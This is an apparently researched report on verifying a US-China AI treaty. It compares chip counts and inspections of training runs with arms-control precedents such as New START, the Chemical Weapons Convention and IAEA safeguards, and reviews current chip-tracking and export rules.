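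Under the draft, a government that suspects a hidden training run at another's military site can request a challenge inspection. The host has 24 hours to grant access, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But the inspection needs the unanimous approval of the Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own bases, a veto other countries would have only if they joined the Council.

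### Classified work that is not AI

Armed forces and intelligence agencies may also use AI chips for other work, such as simulating weapons or breaking codes. Baker and colleagues briefly list several ways to deal with such workloads, including moving them to ordinary processors or to chips designed for that one task. Under a treaty that covered only AI chips, this would protect the work completely, although it might run more slowly. It might not help under MIRI's draft, which also covers supercomputers.

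Another option is to do the same task with a neural network, so that inspectors can check it like any other AI workload. A weather service might accept this, since neural networks can forecast the weather. A weapons laboratory would have to trust the network's results and still submit its work for checking, so it would gain little secrecy.

Inspectors could also try to recognise non-AI work from its code, from how data move between the chips or from the cluster's design. Reading the code would expose the most and examining the cluster's design the least. Baker and colleagues would allow inspectors to look directly at work that isn't sensitive. A state could clear its weather forecasts and university physics in this way, which would leave inspectors fewer chip-hours to account for, though these would still include the classified work.

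Re-execution also raises the problem of who keeps the data. Baker and colleagues give classified intelligence as an example of data that is risky even to store. They suggest that large organisations keep their own logs and hand over records only when asked, or that records be kept for only a few days. Inspectors could also pick a random sample from a list of hashes, so that the agency would need to store only the records they chose. These measures would reduce the chance of a leak from storage, but a trusted cluster would still have to process the sample.

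Baker and colleagues would accept a simple statement of compliance from customers with very little data. Cheating on a large scale would then require the help of an impractical number of small customers. This rule might cover a small government office, but not an agency that sorts intercepted messages in bulk.

### Switching off chips that nobody can verify

If the available checks cannot show that chips are free of prohibited work, MIRI's draft requires the state to switch them off. In-person inspectors or other approved methods must then continuously confirm that the chips stay off. A chip without power reveals nothing about past work unless somebody examines its storage, so switching chips off protects the content of classified computing very well. The state still reveals where the chips are, and it can no longer use them.

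That loss could last for years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip-based monitoring able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although less secure versions might be ready within months. Until then, an intelligence agency that refused inspectors would have to do without its larger groups of AI chips. A rival could also abuse the rule by claiming, shortly before a military crisis, that the checks were inadequate.

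The United States and China would have some protection against this, because either could veto the technical body's decisions. Each could apparently also use its veto to cancel an order to switch off its own chips. The other government could then impose sanctions or, under the draft's provisions for extreme cases, sabotage or attack the facility. All other countries would find such an order much harder to escape.

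MIRI's draft also mentions devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if compliance could not be verified. *Article VII*, the online version, does not list this power. The treaty would oblige a defence ministry to accept such devices, which would be a target for enemy hackers even if both governments had to agree before using them.

A violator can quickly turn switched-off chips back on. Ten thousand H100s would need only 28 hours to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so the other side would have to be alerted within hours and have a response ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying existing chips and dismantling the supply chain would give much more warning, perhaps a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the chips for their peaceful uses.

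Baker and colleagues describe a narrower version, in which inspectors could ask a state to pause some or all of its AI chips while they investigated a suspected violation. They would reserve this for extreme cases because of the economic cost. Armed forces would accept a temporary pause more easily than an indefinite shutdown, but a pause would not affect chips the state had hidden.

### Changing what a state has to reveal

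Some proposals avoid part of the problem by limiting something other than the size of a training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies slow down by using a smaller share of their computing to make AI more capable. Each company would log all its computing, sort it by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, the share used to improve AI falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

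If an intelligence agency used a company's model, the published share of computing for customers would include the agency's use without identifying it. The company's log, however, would record the agency's account, the model, the time and the amount of text, though not the text itself if the agency had opted out of data retention. An auditor who read the log could therefore see when the agency was busy, and a rival state would want to know who the auditor was and what they had seen.

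The scheme applies to companies, so it would not cover a government's own computers unless the government kept similar logs. A company might then do some of its research on a military cluster. Dean and Larsen list the use of outside computers among the evasions that worry them most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deception.

If governments joined an agreement, they would have to decide how to describe secret projects. Dean and Larsen want each report to describe perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random from research that does not make AI more capable, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a fifth of that computing were classified, the sample would have about a 99.9% chance of including at least one classified project. A government would need permission to withhold descriptions of classified projects, and it could use that permission to hide prohibited research.

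Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to confirm a fall from 66% to 20%, but far too imprecise for a limit on individual runs. If the error meant that auditors misjudged 6% of the work done by a million H100s over two weeks, the misjudged work could total about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or some 70 runs at MIRI's limit.

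Restricting the hardware would reveal even less about the work. MIRI's draft would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, as in Scher and Thiergart's pods, or limit the speed of the chips' memory and calculations. If chip makers built such limits into the chips, inspectors could examine the design and a sample of chips at the factory, then count the rest. An agency could use these chips without showing anyone its questions or answers, so limiting training this way would reveal roughly as much as counting chips.

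The limits would have to withstand attacks by a state that has the chips in its own buildings. They would also prevent an agency from doing much training on its own secret data, so it would have to do that work at a monitored site. The chips could still generate synthetic data for training elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and running a model too coarse for most of the rules they examine.

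For simulations, the draft suggests restricting the precision of a chip's calculations. Many physical simulations need high-precision numbers, while AI training works well with much less precise ones. A chip that could calculate quickly only at high precision would therefore suit a weapons laboratory but be a poor choice for training a large model. The laboratory could keep its code secret, as long as inspectors could confirm that nobody had removed the restriction.

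Other proposals regulate what military AI may do but not the computing it uses. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes recommendations published in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts. Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of meaningful human control and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government had officially endorsed the recommendations.

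A state could accept rules requiring human control of attacks without declaring any chips. But inspectors could not tell from a chip count or the size of a training run whether a human had authorised an attack. To verify human control, they would have to examine the command system itself, which armed forces would probably guard even more closely than their data centres.

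## What past arms treaties let inspectors see

Armed forces have admitted rivals to closely guarded sites before. American inspectors lived for years beside a Soviet missile factory, and Russian officers counted the warheads on American missiles. The hosts always kept something hidden, and the treaty texts describe in detail how. The closest precedents for counting chips are the treaties under which inspectors counted missiles and warheads. Inspecting a training run is more like visiting a working chemical or nuclear plant, where the same equipment can serve a permitted or a banned purpose.

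### Monitors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Earlier agreements had covered missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could watch. INF missiles were smaller and their launchers could move at night, so each side needed inspectors on the ground. Coe and Vaynman describe how the two governments reduced what those inspectors would see.

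In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985, the United States asked for access to a single factory and devised a sensor to show whether a missile leaving it was the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Negotiators understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

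*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried the banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors kept the same watch on a Hercules plant in Utah.

At a chip factory, this arrangement would let inspectors at the gate count the products leaving without seeing how they are made, so the host would reveal its output figures but keep its manufacturing secrets. But an SS-20 missile was about 16 metres long, whereas the 320 H100s that could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days would fit in a van, so inspectors would have to open boxes or rely on instruments on the production machines.

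The Votkinsk sensor could pick out banned missiles while hiding the details of permitted ones because the two kinds differed physically. Inspectors of training runs may have no such difference to detect. A prohibited run can consist of the same operations as a permitted one and differ only in their total, and nothing has to leave the building when that total crosses the limit.

### Counting warheads under covers

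New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026). Each country marked every missile and bomber with a permanent identifier and sent the other side the list. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let inspectors read the identifiers, but only from a spot the host's escort chose.

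Warheads needed more care because each sits in a re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it on its way back through the atmosphere, and its shape can reveal something about the design. The host therefore covered the re-entry vehicles, and inspectors counted the covered shapes. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, this gave the actual number on each missile, whereas the earlier START I treaty had assigned each missile a number without counting directly.

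The two sides agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers and inspectors would have found none to count. An AI treaty could use a similar rule and treat every chip as if it trained models around the clock at a fixed speed. Owners would face no questions about their real workloads, but a chatbot service would count as a large training run.

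The annex also limits what inspectors may carry, listing items down to two 30-metre measuring tapes, ten flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape. The host may examine every item and impound any that could serve another purpose. Its escort takes the photographs with the host's camera. Inspectors may bring neutron detectors, but the software on the Russian set can only compare the neutron count with the background level and add up neutrons over a set time, which reveals little about a weapon's design.

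With tools this simple, the host has what Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A chip count could use similar tools, such as a camera, a list of serial numbers and perhaps a power meter. Inspecting a training run requires network taps or a trusted cluster. No host could examine a processor with tens of billions of transistors as thoroughly as it can examine a tape measure.

Under New START, each side could make up to eighteen visits a year. Up to ten of these could be to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors might pick one missile for a warhead count. If a country had put too many warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them within a year. If it had overloaded one missile in twenty, the chance would have been about 40%. The two sides could accept these odds because they also watched the missiles by satellite,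 and because a few extra warheads would hardly have changed the balance between two arsenals of 1,550.

Chip inspectors may have much less room for error than warhead inspectors. To rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a country with a million chips, they would have to account for all but 0.03% of the chips. The same share of New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads is less than half a warhead. New START is therefore a better precedent for a national cap on chips than for a count meant to exclude small training runs.

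Covers are also riskier for chips than for warheads. A state cheating under New START would have wanted to appear to have fewer warheads than it did, so it would have gained nothing by hiding a dummy under a cover. A state that has secretly moved declared chips wants inspectors to believe they are still in place, and a cover over an empty server would help it. Inspectors would therefore have to see the chip itself or get a signed reply from it.

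The two countries had accepted a wider range of inspections under START I. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, which attacks the later treaty as too weak, lists twelve kinds of inspection and exhibition, including visits to suspect sites. START I also allowed continuous monitoring at factories that assembled mobile missiles. Baker points out that the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, for which the stakes were higher. An AI agreement could similarly start with commercial data centres.

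### Why New START ended

Russia did not cite secrecy as a reason for stopping New START's inspections. Russia and the United States suspended visits in 2020 because of COVID-19, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In February 2023 Russia formally suspended inspections and data exchanges. President Putin demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and the United Kingdom into arms control talks. He later said that Russia would keep to the treaty's central limits.

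The treaty expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the Kremlin had offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification, and that President Trump called this a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described a stalemate in which Washington was not holding talks with Moscow and wanted a better agreement that included China. China was reluctant to join, citing its much smaller arsenal.

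In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, says that the United States and Russia had long been used to having their strategic deployments "laid bare". The treaty therefore suggests that nuclear rivals can tolerate the secrecy cost of a careful count for years, but that an unrelated dispute can end the inspections.

An interruption like this would matter sooner in an AI treaty. Almost five years after the last routine visits, the State Department concluded only that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. But a state that shut inspectors out of a site with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days.

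### Managed access at a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies to factories that mostly make legal products. Inspectors routinely visit declared plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies says can cover any facility in another member state, declared or undeclared. Nobody from the accusing or the accused state can serve on the inspection team, although the accusing state may send an observer.

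Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives these deadlines for an undeclared site, counted from when the inspectors arrive at their point of entry to the country.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The host learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
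| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another that encloses it |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the inspectors to the boundary |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host has given them access inside it |

An inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. With the minimum notice, the host can have five days between learning of the inspection and opening the site. Most declared plants must open much sooner. There, the host must bring inspectors to the boundary within 24 hours of their arrival in the country and admit them after a briefing of no more than three hours.

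Inside the boundary, the two sides negotiate how much the inspectors see. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches, but it may take measures needed to protect national security. Among other things, it can:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put shrouds over displays, stocks and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off devices that show data;
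- restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present;
- offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings to enter;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it holds back is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may not use national security as a pretext for concealing a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and may not seek or keep information that is clearly unrelated to the suspicion. The host sees a draft of the report and can ask that unrelated secrets stay within the inspectorate.

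Random selective access works best when a violation is widespread. If inspectors choose 10 of a site's 50 buildings at random, they have a 69% chance of entering at least one that contains banned material when five buildings do, but only a 20% chance when just one does. The host doesn't know which 40 buildings will stay closed, so it has to prepare all 50.

Most of these rules would suit a chip count, since inspectors can count the chips in a computer that is switched off. But the exit rules would have to change. Part X exempts staff and their private cars from searches when they leave, so employees could take AI chips home in their bags. Even with the minimum notice, a day can pass before the first record of departing vehicles, which is enough time to drive away several lorry-loads of servers.

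Inspecting a training run is much harder to fit into this system, because the evidence is in the computers that the host is allowed to log off. Covering a screen does not hide a workload from a network tap, so a host that wanted to protect the workload would have to disconnect the tap or encrypt the traffic, leaving inspectors little to check. The protection would have to be built into the monitoring equipment, as it is with a trusted cluster.

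Five days' notice would also be a bigger problem for inspecting training runs than for inspecting chemical sites. Chemical inspectors can take air, soil and wipe samples as soon as they reach the boundary, and a hurried clean-up may leave traces. The weights and logs from a training run are files, which their owner can delete or replace before inspectors arrive. Managed access to a run is therefore useful only if the chips have already saved evidence that the owner cannot alter, such as the hashes in Shavit's scheme.

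Nobody knows how well managed access would protect a host in a real challenge inspection, because no member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find that states tend not to invoke such rights when the suspected violator has a powerful patron. Part X may also deter accusers by requiring them to support their suspicions with appropriate information, which could expose their spies or satellites. The voting rules do favour the accuser, since stopping a challenge inspection takes three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council. Under MIRI's draft treaty on AI, one of the two founding members could stop such an inspection alone.

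Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that inspections don't rely on accusations. This would make inspections more likely, but the host would have to supply data continuously, and false alarms would lead to inspections of compliant sites.

### Nuclear plants and the American exclusion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more experience of inspecting working plants. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of just over two per facility. According to Baker, states declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Inspectors measure the material, check buildings against their plans and use cameras to watch for anything that moves between visits.

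This system originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in the years before the 1991 Gulf War even though inspectors were visiting its declared sites. In response, governments strengthened the rules, most importantly through the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for certain other checks.

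Article 7 of the model protocol lets the host ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or keep information about making weapons from spreading. The IAEA must still be able to obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The host can therefore hide how a machine works, as long as inspectors can still check whether nuclear material is passing through it.

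Baker finds that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, because such visits are politically much easier there. Under the older agreements, the IAEA's main option was a special inspection, which it has tried only twice, in Romania in 1992 and in North Korea in 1993, where the government refused.

The United States accepted an Additional Protocol with a broad exception that lets it exclude the IAEA from activities with direct national security significance, and from places and information connected with them. The US government decides what falls under the exception. Other governments could tolerate this because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors do not need to prove that it has none. An AI treaty would restrict the United States, and an exclusion for its military computers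 would keep inspectors from the chips that China most wanted to check.

The IAEA's record is a fairly good precedent for chip counting. Nuclear material and AI chips both have civilian and military uses, and a country's undeclared stocks of either are harder to find than its declared ones. But nuclear material gives off radiation and usually needs recognisable facilities, whereas AI chips give off heat like any other computer and can sit unused in an ordinary warehouse.

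Inspections of training runs resemble nuclear inspections mainly in the form of protection they give to secrets. A nuclear inspector can confirm the quantities entering and leaving a process without learning how it works. A data centre also has measurable inputs, such as electricity and chip-hours, but many different workloads can use the same amount of each. Inspectors therefore have to learn more about what happened inside.

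Baker judges nuclear verification favourably overall. The strongest system for each of three kinds of treaty has had no known major failure and detected every known attempt at a serious violation. But there were only a few such attempts, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

### A yes or no about a warhead

Cutting the number of warheads, and not just missiles, could require inspectors to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector could do this, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the design. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers, devices that analyse a measurement and show inspectors only the conclusion. A typical design works as follows:

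1. A detector inside a shielded case measures the radiation from the container.
2. A simple processor checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the container holds more than a certain mass of plutonium and whether the plutonium is suitable for weapons.
3. The device shows a green or a red light and erases the measurement.

Another design compares the container with a reference warhead. The two sides then don't have to agree on criteria, but inspectors need proof that the reference is genuine. Several governments have helped build prototypes, but no arms treaty has yet used one to confirm warheads.

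The host and the inspectors both have to trust the box that measures the warhead. The host worries that the box secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a green light. They can build several boxes to the same design and let inspectors take some apart, but the host will not let a box leave once it has measured a real warhead. Inspectors therefore have to examine other copies and assume that the one they used was the same.

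A chip count has less need for such a barrier, since inspectors come to learn the number of chips, although a barrier could show only whether the total was below a cap. A barrier seems a natural choice for a run inspection, where inspectors need to know only whether the total FLOP stayed below the limit, but its result would be harder to trust than a warhead measurement. A warhead's radiation comes from the warhead itself, and its owner cannot easily imitate it without similar material. No physical signal gives a run's total FLOP, so the barrier would have to calculate it from logs, network records or power readings, and a device that worked correctly could still show a green light for a false log.

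### Refusals and their causes

Governments have also rejected inspections, and records of those decisions help show how much secrecy mattered. In the clearest case, the disarmament talks between the two world wars, France wanted inspections for any limit on land or air forces. Britain opposed them, for reasons recorded in Cabinet papers that Coe and Vaynman cite. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some British stocks of war material were dangerously low. This would have shown that Britain's promise to help defend France against a German attack was worth little. American officials similarly feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

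Much of what Britain wanted to hide was a quantity rather than a design, and a count would have revealed it. This is a reason not to assume that chip counts are harmless. A government with far fewer AI chips than its allies or rivals believe has the same motive to refuse a count, and covers or better instruments would not help it.

Secrecy was one of several obstacles in the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. According to Daley, the two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the visits would have created opportunities to spy as well as to check compliance.

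An invented example illustrates Daley's point that both numbers were political judgements. If instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, three visits would give a 6% chance of reaching the test site and seven would give 14%. Inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but neither number of visits could have removed the risk of missing a test.

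Later that year, the two governments signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind for which a ban would have required intrusive inspections. States may treat AI the same way, by limiting large data centres visible to satellites and leaving training runs unrestricted.

Negotiators trying to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention faced a problem closer to that of inspecting training runs. The convention has no inspectorate, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not give confidence that states were complying and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Daley lists disputes over export controls, commercial confidentiality and research on defences against biological weapons. Secrecy was a large part of the last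 two, while the dispute over export controls was mainly about trade and access to technology.

The American objections also strengthened each other, because visits that are unlikely to expose a cheat aren't worth even a small leak of secrets. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents in a plant full of unrelated commercial secrets. Inspectors of training runs would face much the same difficulty in an AI data centre, though inspectors who only count chips would not.

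Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War for two reasons that outsiders found hard to tell apart. At first, it was hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. Much of this came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it continued to obstruct visits. Coe and Vaynman attribute this later obstruction to Saddam's fear for his own survival.

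Saddam Hussein had good reason to be afraid. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors wanted to enter presidential palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. They wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also ran his personal protection. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind.

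American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if Iraq could have safely opened up to inspectors. That is hard to test, since the United States also wanted the regime gone. Their evidence for Saddam's motive is stronger, because it includes captured recordings of him and his officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime.

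In an AI treaty, the equivalent of the Special Security Office would be an intelligence agency that trained models on the same chips it used to analyse intercepted messages. If it turned inspectors away, the other side could not tell whether the agency was hiding an oversized training run or its ordinary intelligence work. Counting chips could cause a similar dispute at an undeclared base, but only over whether the base held AI chips.

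### Who does the inspecting

Past arms treaties also differed in who carried out the inspections. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University that covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the two states inspected each other in 95% of cases. International institutions provided the inspectors for 4.9% of mechanisms in bilateral treaties and 47.4% in multilateral ones.

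These percentages are consistent with 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which had institutional inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of which did. The bilateral cases are also not independent, because many came from a few negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Still, the pattern matters for a possible agreement between the United States and China, because several ways of protecting a chip count depend on a neutral inspectorate that keeps addresses and serial numbers to itself. Bilateral treaties have rarely had one.

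Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with site visits as a backup. But a camera in a uranium store mostly records material that doesn't move. A continuous record of computing would reveal a laboratory's or agency's pattern of work, so the nuclear precedent doesn't establish that states would tolerate it.

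The database also contains ten promises not to interfere with national technical means and seven bans on concealment, all in bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties have included such rules too, although Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty with this protection would be novel. Article XV of the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed, contains both kinds of rule. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, also forbids interference with national technical means. A promise not to hide data centres from satellites would therefore have multilateral precedents, and it would reveal nothing about the code inside.

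Staffing creates a bigger secrecy problem for AI inspections than it did for older inspectorates. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years of service. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that an inspectorate could lose talent. For the host, the greater danger may be that a former inspector joins a competitor and remembers how the host trains models. Inspectors who had only counted chips would know less that a competitor could use.

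### Secrets that inspectors could copy

The inspectors at Votkinsk could not take missiles away with them, and the covered warheads that Americans counted on Russian bases stayed there. AI chips are similar because nobody can reproduce one by looking at it. Model weights are different because they fit on a pocket-sized drive, and anyone who copies them has the working model, not just a description of it.

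Inspectors would also have difficulty confirming that a state had destroyed model weights, because weights can be copied. Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors could watch the other destroy its missiles. A state that had carried out a prohibited training run could delete the weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors could confirm the destruction of chips more reliably, although any weights already trained on them could survive.

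Baker argues that because states accepted inspectors or equipment near sensitive nuclear sites, they might accept them near sensitive computers, provided that engineers first develop inspection methods that protect private data. The comparison is convincing for an escorted visitor who reads serial numbers in a server hall. It is weaker for a network tap, because the tap has to handle the secret data itself, and no state that hosted nuclear inspectors had to accept one on the computers that held its warhead designs.

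## What governments have accepted and refused on AI monitoring

No government has yet had to decide whether to let a rival's inspectors into its AI data centres, because no treaty requires it. But governments have decided smaller questions. American lawmakers want to track exported chips, foreign buyers have disclosed information to get those chips, and regulators have ordered AI companies to report on training. Nearly all of these arrangements are domestic or one-sided, so they are indirect evidence of what rivals would accept from each other.

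### Tracking exported chips

In 2025, Republican and Democratic members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which would have given the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, if anyone disabled the tracking.

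The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill would also make chip manufacturers pass on credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Senate put a version into its annual defence bill. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had discussed the Act and two related chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

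By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman who had to approve including it in the final defence package had done so. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The approval mattered because a different chip measure had dropped out of the previous year's package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

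The latest version of the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Like a chip count, both establish where chips are without showing what they compute. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants each exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Location attestation could identify the country without revealing a data centre's address.

The bill applies only to chips that leave the United States, so American officials would learn where other countries keep their chips without disclosing anything about chips on American soil. Support for the bill shows that many lawmakers consider tracking useful, but it does not show that they would let China track chips in Texas or Virginia.

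Nvidia's position has changed under political pressure. An industry group that includes the company had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A few days before Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Commercial customers may accept this to keep their supply of chips, but a foreign defence ministry would want to know what else the software could report.

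### China's complaint about back doors

The Chinese government objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely. It told the company to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

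The summons is the clearest sign that China sees secret or foreign-controlled functions in chips as a security threat. It does not show that China would refuse a reciprocal count. Under the American bill, China would give up information and get none in return, whereas a treaty could give it the same kind of information about American chips.

But reciprocity would not remove the fear of back doors. A government that suspects Nvidia of hiding functions in a chip has little reason to trust that chip to report only its location. China might therefore find it easier to let escorted inspectors read serial numbers than to accept attestation, even though inspectors would see more of the building.

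In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of some chips to China. The conditions included independent testing in the United States and a requirement that buyers screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. A Chinese cloud company that accepted these terms would be checking its customers on behalf of a foreign government.

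Few Chinese companies ordered the H200, the most advanced chip available to them under licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying this is because China is trying to build its own chips. Security fears and the screening conditions may also have discouraged buyers, but low sales alone cannot show how much either mattered.

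### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can use American chips without importing them by renting them over the internet from a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this by requiring suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

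The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For the chips in the earlier examples, which perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the threshold works out as follows:

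1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the same estimate for H100s and H200s. At 40% utilisation, 750 such chips would need about 39 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and a little over a year to perform 10²⁵. Training Llama 3.1 405B again would take four years. BIS therefore makes it hard to train a leading model on rented chips, and it does so without asking anyone to measure the size of a run.

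The threshold applies to the capacity one company gets from a single data centre or several linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that sites can count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. A company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of five unconnected sites without passing the threshold. If it secretly used all five sites for one model, each operator might see only its own part of the job.

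To comply, suppliers must learn a good deal about a data centre's business. They must keep records of how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide the information, according to Katten, the authorities will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests caution about this presumption, since a data centre may have honest reasons to keep secrets. For instance, one that also served its own country's intelligence agency might not want to discuss its customers with an American supplier.

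The rule does not require anyone to hand over code, weights or training data, but it can still require some information about workloads. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so somebody must establish that the chips are used for this purpose. The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, so a supplier may need to know both who rents the chips and who the finished model is for.

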